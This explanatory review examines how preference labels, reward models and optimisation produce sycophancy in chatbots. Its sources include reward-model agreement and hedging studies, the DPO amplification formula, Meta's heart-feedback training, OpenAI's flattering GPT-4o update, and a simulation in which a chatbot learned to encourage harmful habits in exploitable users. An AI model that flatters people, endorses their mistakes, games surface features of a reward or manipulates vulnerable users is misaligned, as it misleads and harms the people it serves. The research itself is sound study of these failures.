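Preference labels may also explain less of chatbots' behaviour than researchers assume. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts agreed that preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They used three sycophancy tests on each model, for a total of nine comparisons.

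Most of the sycophancy was present before training on preference labels began. After instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the ELEPHANT questions, the models scored 41% to 53% before instruction tuning and 75% to 84% after it.

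These results weaken the claim that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy, at least in models like these three. They do not rule out reward models as a source, because the developers of all three trained directly on preferred and rejected answers at this stage, without a separate reward model. The example answers used in instruction tuning may also reflect preference labels indirectly, if chatbots trained on such labels wrote them.

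### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Sharma and colleagues tested how the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scores replies to mistaken users. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The possible replies to each message were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

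The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it favoured the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates how much the model rewards agreement, because the bare corrections gave no detail, while each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 drafts as scored by a similar reward model. Explained corrections are a fairer comparison, and against good ones the sycophantic replies lost much of their advantage.

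Five crowdworkers also compared each explained correction with the sycophantic reply. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood convinces people who don't already believe it. It did not measure how much people enjoy being told they are right, which may push an actual user's choice further toward the sycophantic reply.

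Fein and colleagues tested whether five reward models, the same ones they tested for length bias, defer to a user's suggestion. A reward model might reasonably defer when it cannot identify the correct answer, so they kept only questions for which the model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model favored it.

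| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Agreement is often correct, so the split counts it as a fault only when the suggestion is wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows why both columns matter, because it accepted nearly all of the right suggestions but also more than half of the wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted right suggestions only a few points less often and accepted far fewer wrong ones.

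All five reward models in the table already favoured the correct answer when the user made no suggestion, so a user suggesting that answer should not have changed their choice. Yet DeBERTa switched to a wrong answer about 40% of the time after the user suggested the correct one, and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did so 16% of the time. Any added sentence seems to disturb these models' scores, and some of their agreement with wrong suggestions may come from this instability rather than from agreement bias. The questions also came from tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the results concern factual agreement and do not show whether these reward models would favour responses that praise the sister or endorse her silence.

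### Why removing agreement also removes justified agreement

Developers might hope to find the signal for agreement inside a reward model and delete it. Fein and colleagues tried this with a method that worked for simpler biases. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers average the activations over examples that have a feature and over examples that lack it, and the difference between the averages gives a direction, p. They then remove whatever part of an answer's activations, h, lies along that direction:

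$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing justified agreement or causing other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

Such an overlap causes trouble, as an invented example shows. Suppose an answer earns 3.8 points for accuracy and 4.0 for matching the user's suggestion, and 3.2 of the 3.8 accuracy points lie along the agreement direction. If the user suggests a wrong answer, that answer scores 4.0 and beats the accurate one, which scores 3.8. If the user suggests the right answer, it scores 7.8 and a wrong answer scores 0.

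Deleting the direction removes all the points for agreement and 3.2 of the points for accuracy. The accurate answer now scores 0.6 and a wrong answer scores 0, whether the user suggested the right answer or a wrong one. The accurate answer still ranks first, but a small difference in wording could reverse a lead of 0.6. The reward model will rank fewer wrong suggestions first than before, but it will also rank some right suggestions below wrong answers they used to beat by 7.8 points.

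The overlap probably comes from the training data. When users' claims are mostly valid and raters prefer replies that accept them, the preferred replies tend to be both accurate and in agreement with the user, so training does little to make a reward model represent agreement and accuracy separately.

Chatbots may separate genuine from sycophantic agreement more clearly than reward models do. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers found separate directions in language models for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without changing the others. Reward models usually start out as language models, so they may inherit some of this separation. Fein and colleagues intervened only on the final layer, just before the score, so the two kinds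 of agreement may still be distinct in earlier layers.

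## Hedging: softened corrections, vague claims and stated uncertainty

A chatbot can hedge to avoid contradicting a mistaken user without agreeing with her. A writer may weaken a claim to be kind, to avoid being wrong, or because the facts are in doubt, and raters and reward models treat these cases differently.

### One correction in four wordings

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a toast for her grandparents' anniversary. Her draft says that they met at the opening of the Sydney Opera House in 1971. The building opened in 1973, and the chatbot could respond to the mistake in several ways:

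| Wording | Reply | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | "The Opera House opened in 1973, not 1971." | The draft is wrong, and the right year is 1973 |
| Softened correction | "You might want to check that date, as the Opera House opened in 1973." | The same, put as a suggestion |
| Vague claim | "The Opera House opened around that time." | Nothing that would lead her to change the draft |
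| Stated uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think the Opera House opened in 1973." | The probable year, and a reason to look it up |

The softened correction protects the user's feelings by leaving the change up to her, but still gives her the year. The vague claim avoids the risk of error because it would be true of either year. Stated uncertainty is a claim about how much the chatbot knows, so it is accurate only if the chatbot's knowledge is uncertain.

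In real replies, these kinds of hedging can be hard to tell apart. "You might want to check that date", with nothing after it, is polite but leaves the user to find the right year herself. An expression of doubt can also be mere politeness. Cox, Wester and van Berkel point out in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) that people sometimes say "I'm probably wrong but..." when they are fairly certain, and that both sides understand the phrase as a way of saving face. When a chatbot expresses doubt, the user may not know whether the doubt is real. If she takes real doubt for politeness, she may put an unchecked date in the toast, and if she makes the opposite mistake, she may keep 1971.

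The best-known account of why people soften what they say is the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, set out in their 1987 book *Politeness*. They took up Goffman's idea of face and divided it in two. Positive face is a person's wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A correction threatens both, because it implies that the user got something wrong and presses her to change it. In the theory, the seriousness of such a threat depends on three things:

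$$W = D + P + R$$

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in their culture. The sum, W, is schematic because none of the three has a natural unit. As W rises, speakers move from a blunt statement to a friendly one ("Lovely toast! Let's just fix the year"), then to a deferential one ("you might want to check"), then to a hint, and finally to silence.

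Brown and Levinson treat hedges such as "might" mainly as deference, and vagueness as a way of hinting that lets speakers deny they meant any criticism. A rater could therefore find both a softened correction and a vague claim polite, although only the softened correction gets the error fixed. Stated uncertainty fits the theory only when the speaker is actually sure. Otherwise, it gives the user information they need.

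### The penalty for admitting doubt

Fein and colleagues tested stated uncertainty on the same five reward models they had tested for length bias and agreement bias. They used four sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning, school mathematics and academic subjects. Each answer came in a direct form, "The answer is...", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". For a reward model that is competent at the task, they proposed this ideal order:

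$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A reward model should score a correct answer at least as high as an incorrect one, however the chatbot words either. Hedging a correct answer adds needless doubt, so it should not raise the score, while hedging an incorrect one warns the user, so it should not lower the score.

The reward models came nowhere near this order. The first two columns below are averages over the four sets of questions:

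| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beat direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |

All five reward models usually preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers, where it chose the hedged version 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the five models then preferred the confident wrong answer to the hedged correct one more often than not.

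DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it works out at only about 50% without the hedge, so it had little room to fall. DeBERTa also tends to score longer text higher, which may have offset part of the penalty because the hedge adds seven words.

Penalizing a hedged answer might be reasonable when the reward model can tell which answer is right. Fein and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions on which each reward model had ranked a wrong answer above the right one. On these questions, the three Skywork models still scored the direct version of the right answer above its hedged version 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. The penalty seems to have little to do with how well the reward model can identify the right answer.

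The effect of the hedge also seems to be a fairly simple response to wording. Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with the hedge from the models' activations, and the average loss of accuracy came within four points of zero for every model. The same method had failed for agreement. But they tested only one fixed sentence, placed before short answers. A reward model may respond differently to a long medical answer that explains why the evidence is mixed.

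Earlier research found a similar preference for confidence expressed in numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, to answers from RewardBench. They compared two copies of each answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, whether the answer had originally been the better or the worse of its pair.

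Leng and colleagues also asked chatbots to state their confidence on common-sense questions. The chatbots' scores were spread over the scale before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards, as one would expect if training passed the reward model's preference for confidence on to them. However, one of the two chatbots in the main comparison had learned directly from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, so the preference may come from the labels too.

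There is some evidence that assertiveness affects how people rate answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), the researchers told chatbots to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves and found that crowdworkers overlooked factual errors more often in assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

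The correlation doesn't show that assertive wording caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The cautious chatbots were also instructed to write as if unfamiliar with the topic, which probably made some answers less useful as well as less confident. The misjudged errors are stronger evidence, because the researchers checked the facts independently. These misjudgments suggest that a rater can mark an honest admission of doubt as a mistake.

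Stating doubt therefore tends to lower the reward, whereas the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often scored a vague answer above the specific one that people preferred. A vague answer can sound confident because it doesn't have to state any doubt. If a reward model had both tendencies, a policy trained on it would receive more reward for saying that the Opera House opened "around that time" than for giving 1973 with a warning that the date might be wrong.

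### Whether softened disagreement sounds warmer

None of those experiments asked anyone about warmth. The nearest evidence comes from research on how people respond to polite robots and chatbots.

Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013) showed people videos of humans and robots helping someone with a task. Helpers seemed more considerate and likeable, and less controlling, when they used hedges or discourse markers (conversational words such as "like" or "you know"). However, these helpers were giving advice, which does not necessarily involve contradicting anyone.

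*Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making* (2020) describes an earlier study in which politeness made a robot that controlled access seem friendlier. In another study it describes, people felt more positive towards a robot when its disagreement came from a separate box instead of its own body. This distanced the robot from the disagreement without hedging it. *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises research in which direct, task-focused tones may make a chatbot seem clearer and more efficient but less warm. A direct tone can lack other things besides hedges, such as sympathy and small talk.

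Cox and colleagues studied something closer to a correction. They asked 158 people to imagine being about to go against advice, for instance by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. GPT-4o then tried to dissuade them in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told them what they should and shouldn't do. In the polite style, it used phrases such as "perhaps you might consider". In the third style, it blurted out disapproval and then corrected itself.

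People who got the polite version reported less anger than those who got the direct one (1.73 against 2.45) and felt less threat to their freedom (2.00 against 2.75), both on seven-point scales. They also found it more persuasive. They said they would change their plans in about 33% of their written responses, compared with 11% for the direct version. The study had no warmth scale, but some participants called the polite chatbot "kind" and "friendly" in their comments. Others found it bland, and a few found it condescending.

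The difference may not be due to politeness alone. The researchers told GPT-4o that the direct version did not need to give reasons, while the polite version could explain why a salad might be the better choice. People may have resented getting an order without an explanation. The chatbot was also objecting to a plan to eat a burger, and people may react differently when it corrects a factual error, such as the wrong year for an opening.

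In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) kept the disagreement fixed and changed how the reply expressed it. They started with replies telling Reddit users who had asked about their behavior in a conflict that they had behaved badly. Language models then rewrote these replies to be more receptive, that is, to show more willingness to engage with the other person's view. The rewrites hedged claims, stressed common ground, acknowledged the user's perspective and put criticism in more positive terms, but still told the user that they were in the wrong.

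Two hundred people compared the versions and rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They also generally thought the user would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies. The gain was slightly larger, 1.66 points, among participants who thought the user was in the wrong, so sympathy for the user's side alone doesn't explain it. For chatbot replies, the gain was only 0.13 points.

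The small gain for chatbots matters because a reward model mostly scores chatbots' answers. The human replies were often harsh, and rewriting them probably helped a good deal by removing insults. Chatbots were already more receptive, so there was less to improve. A separate analysis of 2,860 texts that people had rated for receptiveness supports this reading. Each feature was scored from 0 to 4, and each point of hedging raised the predicted rating by 0.107, about as much as a point of acknowledging the other person's view (0.130). Each point of hostility or contempt lowered it by 0.351.

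Asking a chatbot to soften its verdict can also change the verdict. Isley and colleagues tested whether chatbots blamed the user less when the user told the story than when a neutral narrator did. On their measure, 0.5 means the choice of narrator makes no overall difference, and higher values mean more deference to the user. Instructing the chatbots to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the chatbots wrote a reply first and then revised its wording, both scores stayed close to 0.5. Developers who only ask for gentler corrections may therefore also get fewer corrections.

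These studies make it likely that a softened correction sounds warmer than a blunt one. But this is inferred from ratings of likeability, anger and quality, and it is the least tested part of the argument that friendliness labels reward hedging. The effect of stated uncertainty is even harder to predict. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1973" might sound modest, or as if the chatbot hadn't tried to find out. A direct test would ask people to rate only the warmth of the four Opera House replies, matched for length.

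### Hedges add words

The lengths need to match because a hedge usually makes a sentence longer. If raters favour longer answers for some other reason, their labels may appear to favour hedging too. An apparent preference for length could also reflect a preference for softer wording. Some participants who got the direct feedback from Cox and colleagues' chatbot wanted a fuller reply, and one suggested "more fluff or flair", which could mean gentler wording or just more words.

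Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide an unusually clear example. They were studying whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice on one subject would prefer it on others. As a control, they trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers gave sound advice and the politer one was labelled as preferred. This is one of the few cases in which the label for training a reward model comes close to friendliness. The answers differed in other ways as well:

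| Average per answer | Politer answer (preferred) | Other answer (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 |
| Hedge words | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Hedge words per 100 tokens | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The preferred, politer answers contained 37% more hedge words than the rejected ones, but they were also 29% longer. At the rejected answers' rate of hedging, the extra length alone would have added about 1.3 of the 1.6 additional hedge words, so most of the apparent preference for hedging in these labels comes from length. The answers also differed in other ways. For example, 41% of the preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected ones did.

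Puri and Prakash trained Skywork-Llama-8B on these pairs and tested it on 799 new ones, each containing one harmful and one sound piece of advice. The correlation between the difference in the model's scores for the two pieces and their difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 before the politeness training to 0.26 after it.

The same training had a worse side effect, which was that the reward model trained on politeness scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. The original model never did. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may be partly responsible, because the harmful answers in the test contained more hedge words on average (3.40 against 2.63). They also note that the harmful answers were more reassuring, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

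Hedged answers aren't always longer. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study tended to be shorter than ordinary ones, because a writer who knows little about a topic makes fewer claims. Isley and colleagues' softer rewrites were on average 6.5 words longer than the human replies and 0.6 words shorter than the chatbots' replies, so length is unlikely to explain why people preferred them.

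Counting hedge words also misses vagueness. In one of Puri and Prakash's control pairs, a user asks how to stop the headaches that come on every afternoon at work. The politer answer thanks the user for reaching out, sympathises, and recommends water, breaks and a doctor if the headaches persist, but it doesn't suggest a cause. The rejected answer gives much the same advice, hedged with "might", "in many cases" and "generally", and names two possible causes, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain. A word count would rate the rejected answer as more hedged, even though it is more specific.

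## How optimising a friendly signal produces flattery

A reward model's preferences have little effect until a policy trains on its scores. The policy can then change its answers to raise them, and a slight preference for agreement might grow into a habit of flattering nearly everyone. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. Friendliness labels rise with agreement.
2. The reward model learns part of that link.
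3. Training moves the policy toward whatever raises the score most easily.
4. The usual checks do not notice.

The evidence for these premises varies in strength. Most of it concerns overall preference or thumbs-up ratings, but Meta has trained a chatbot on a signal closer to friendliness.

### Whether friendliness labels rise with agreement

Overall preference labels weakly favour agreement. The more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in two of the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. The medical studies of empathy ratings did not isolate agreement with patients' beliefs.

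Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that endorses a false belief. The answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may share it and think the answer is correct. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also labels the answers. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own questions, favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture but does not test it.

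Meta's signal is a heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. They read through the data and found that hearts typically went to encouraging messages, messages that ended a conversation positively, and factual answers that seemed correct to the user. They did not measure agreement, but an answer that confirms a user's false belief will also seem correct to that user, so hearts could favour agreement even when users mean to reward accuracy.

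### How much of the link the reward model learns

A reward model can learn to reward agreement even if raters do not. In the earlier calculation, agreement received a weight of 0.37 because it helped to predict warmth. If raters do favour agreement, their ratings also train the model to reward it.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They consider questions in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the first answer:

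$$r_1 - r_0 = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 59% of the time, the difference in reward, which equals the log-odds of that choice, is 0.36. With many answers, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer is above zero.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than correction if raters strongly dislike a few of the agreeing answers. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is gross flattery and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the flattery. The weighted average is −0.09, so the reward model would score agreement slightly lower on average.

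The proof assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most questions, but on many others they would reward a policy more for endorsing the user's mistake.

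Han and colleagues trained Meta's reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would receive a heart. The model usually distinguished messages that received one from those that did not, and its scores hardly depended on length, with a correlation of 0.10. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for improving tone and style. Such a reward can be risky even if it does not favour agreement, because if a kind falsehood scores as high as a kind correction, the reward does not steer the policy towards the correction.

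### From a small difference in reward to a habit

Training usually balances a high average reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that achieves the best balance:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

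Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. The formula multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user has written the opening of a novel and believes it is ready to send to literary agents. The starting model gives one of two equally warm answers, both of which praise the dialogue. In 90% of cases it also points out that the first three pages repeat a scene, and in the other 10% it agrees that the opening is ready. The reward model scores the agreeing answer 0.366 higher. This is the unrounded weight from the earlier calculation, and it corresponds to raters choosing agreement 59% of the time.

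With β at 0.1, the difference in reward divided by β is 3.66, and the exponential of 3.66 is about 39. The odds of the agreeing answer rise from 1 to 9 to about 39 to 9, so its probability rises from 10% to 81%. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | Odds of the agreeing answer multiplied by | Probability of the agreeing answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 19% |
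| 0.2 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 39 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 1,510 | 99% |

A larger β therefore limits the shift, but it also limits any useful changes the reward would have produced. If the two answers had started out equally likely, a β of 1 would have given the agreeing answer a probability of 59%, equal to its share of the raters' choices. Smaller values of β turn a preference that raters show slightly more often than not into something the chatbot does almost every time.

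How strongly β restrains optimisation depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so a β of 0.1 could be a strong restraint for one reward model and a weak one for another.

The final rate of agreement also depends on the starting rate. If the model had at first agreed in only one answer in a thousand, the same 39-fold rise in the odds would have raised the rate to less than 4%.

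*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training amplifies surface features such as agreement because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. The formula has no term for effort, but it favours answers the model already gives often. Suppose the starting model also has a third answer, which explains the repetition and offers a rewrite of the scene. Raters like it best, and it scores 0.6 above the plain correction. The model starts by giving the plain correction 89.9% of the time, the agreeing answer 10% and the third answer 0.1%. With β at 0.1, the agreeing answer rises to 75% and the third answer only to 8%.

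With β at 0.05, the best answer rises to 52% and the agreeing one falls back to 48%. Stronger optimisation does not always mean more sycophancy, because it increasingly favours the highest scores, however rare the answers that earn them. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the change can reverse in this way. They also give an exact expression for its size:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

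A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's own answers. In the example with two answers, the covariance is 3.41 and the average is 4.79, so the change is 3.41/4.79 = 0.71, the rise from 10% to 81%. Sycophancy increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards, and decreases if correcting answers are. When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

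### What happened under real optimisation

In best-of-N, a simpler way to optimise, the developer draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the agreeing answer about the novel scores higher by any amount, the developer keeps it whenever it appears among the drafts. The probability that it appears is 34% with four drafts and 81% with sixteen.

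Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction with best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement had a higher average reward than correction, and fell on questions where correction had the higher average. A policy trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the instruction-tuned model they compared it with.

Sharma and colleagues, whose analysis of preference labels found a modest reward for matching users' beliefs, also optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They tracked three forms of sycophancy:

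- **Feedback sycophancy** is judging a piece of writing more favourably when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- **Answer sycophancy** is a change in accuracy after the user hints at what the answer might be.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** is repeating a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.

Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per question from an earlier Claude model reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. The researchers report no such rise in answer sycophancy. Mimicry sycophancy moved in opposite directions even though both procedures used the same reward model. The procedures used different starting models and questions, and either difference could change the answers that the reward model scored.

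Sharma and colleagues modified the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement of it, before each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with the modified version consistently gave less sycophantic answers than with the original.

In a harder test, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Choosing the answers that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest again reduced sycophancy on average. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers highest. The ideal scorer presumably failed only when none of the answers was truthful, so the reward model often ranked a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

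None of these reward models learned from friendliness labels. Meta's experiment comes closer. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the versions on real users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
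|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers barely changed. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, so the policy learned to end conversations. Those messages probably received more hearts because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

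This is good evidence that a policy will exploit an easy feature of a friendly signal. But that feature was saying goodbye, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbot also agreed with users more. The version that put moderate weight on the signal gained hearts with little loss of helpfulness and no repetitive farewells, so the problem depended on the signal's weight as well as its flaws.

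### Why the usual checks can miss it

Developers often test a reward model by checking how many pairs of answers it ranks correctly. Doubling every score would not change that figure, but in the novel example it would raise the agreeing answer from 81% to 99%. Lamparth and colleagues point out more broadly that such tests use a fixed set of answers, while the trained policy writes new ones. A reward model can do well on the test and still favour flattery in answers outside it.

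Tests on users can fail for a different reason, which is that users may reward flattery. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate. The prediction is therefore a good forecast of how many hearts users will leave, but if users leave hearts for flattery, flattery will raise both the predicted and the real rate and so look like an improvement. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the prediction only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

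OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

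OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written the week after the update, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

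An invented example shows how this could happen without a fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than an agreeing one, and user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the frank answer's combined score is 0.14 higher. With equal weights, the agreeing answer's combined score is 0.10 higher. With β at 0.1, a model that agrees 10% of the time at the start would end up agreeing 3% of the time under the first weighting and 23% under equal weights.

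Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

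These accounts are strong evidence that the usual checks can miss flattery, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused it. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no comparison with a model trained without that signal. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without them and keep all the other changes. That would still show only the effect of thumbs-up ratings, which users give for many reasons besides friendliness.

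Simulations can isolate the feedback signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to indulge, and some rated replies highly for encouraging them. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice at first, but learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, it learned to identify them from details in the conversation and still responded appropriately to the other users.

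The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average across users would have hidden most of the harm, because 98% of users still received good advice. Williams and colleagues designed the users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that such harm can occur, but not how often it does.

### Sycophancy from other sources

One objection is that chatbots are already sycophantic before preference training, as Yang and colleagues found in three open models. To look for the source in the training data, they identified a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how far the training examples lay along it. The averages were broadly similar for preference data and the example answers used in instruction tuning, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples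 during instruction tuning as during preference training. The four datasets furthest along the direction were all from instruction tuning.

The same analysis gives some support to the first premise, because the preferred answers lay further along the direction than the rejected ones in all three model families. However, training on these preferences changed behaviour only modestly. The largest increase was in Tülu 3, which went from 84.8% to 92.0% on a test of agreement with users' opinions. This roughly doubled its odds of agreeing, far less than the 39-fold increase possible under the formula.

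Sycophancy can also rise without any friendly signal. Preference training raised OLMo 3's sycophancy on the opinion test by 2.2 points, and a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check raised it by another 11.7. Supervised warmth training, which imitates warm examples and uses no reward model, may also increase sycophancy.

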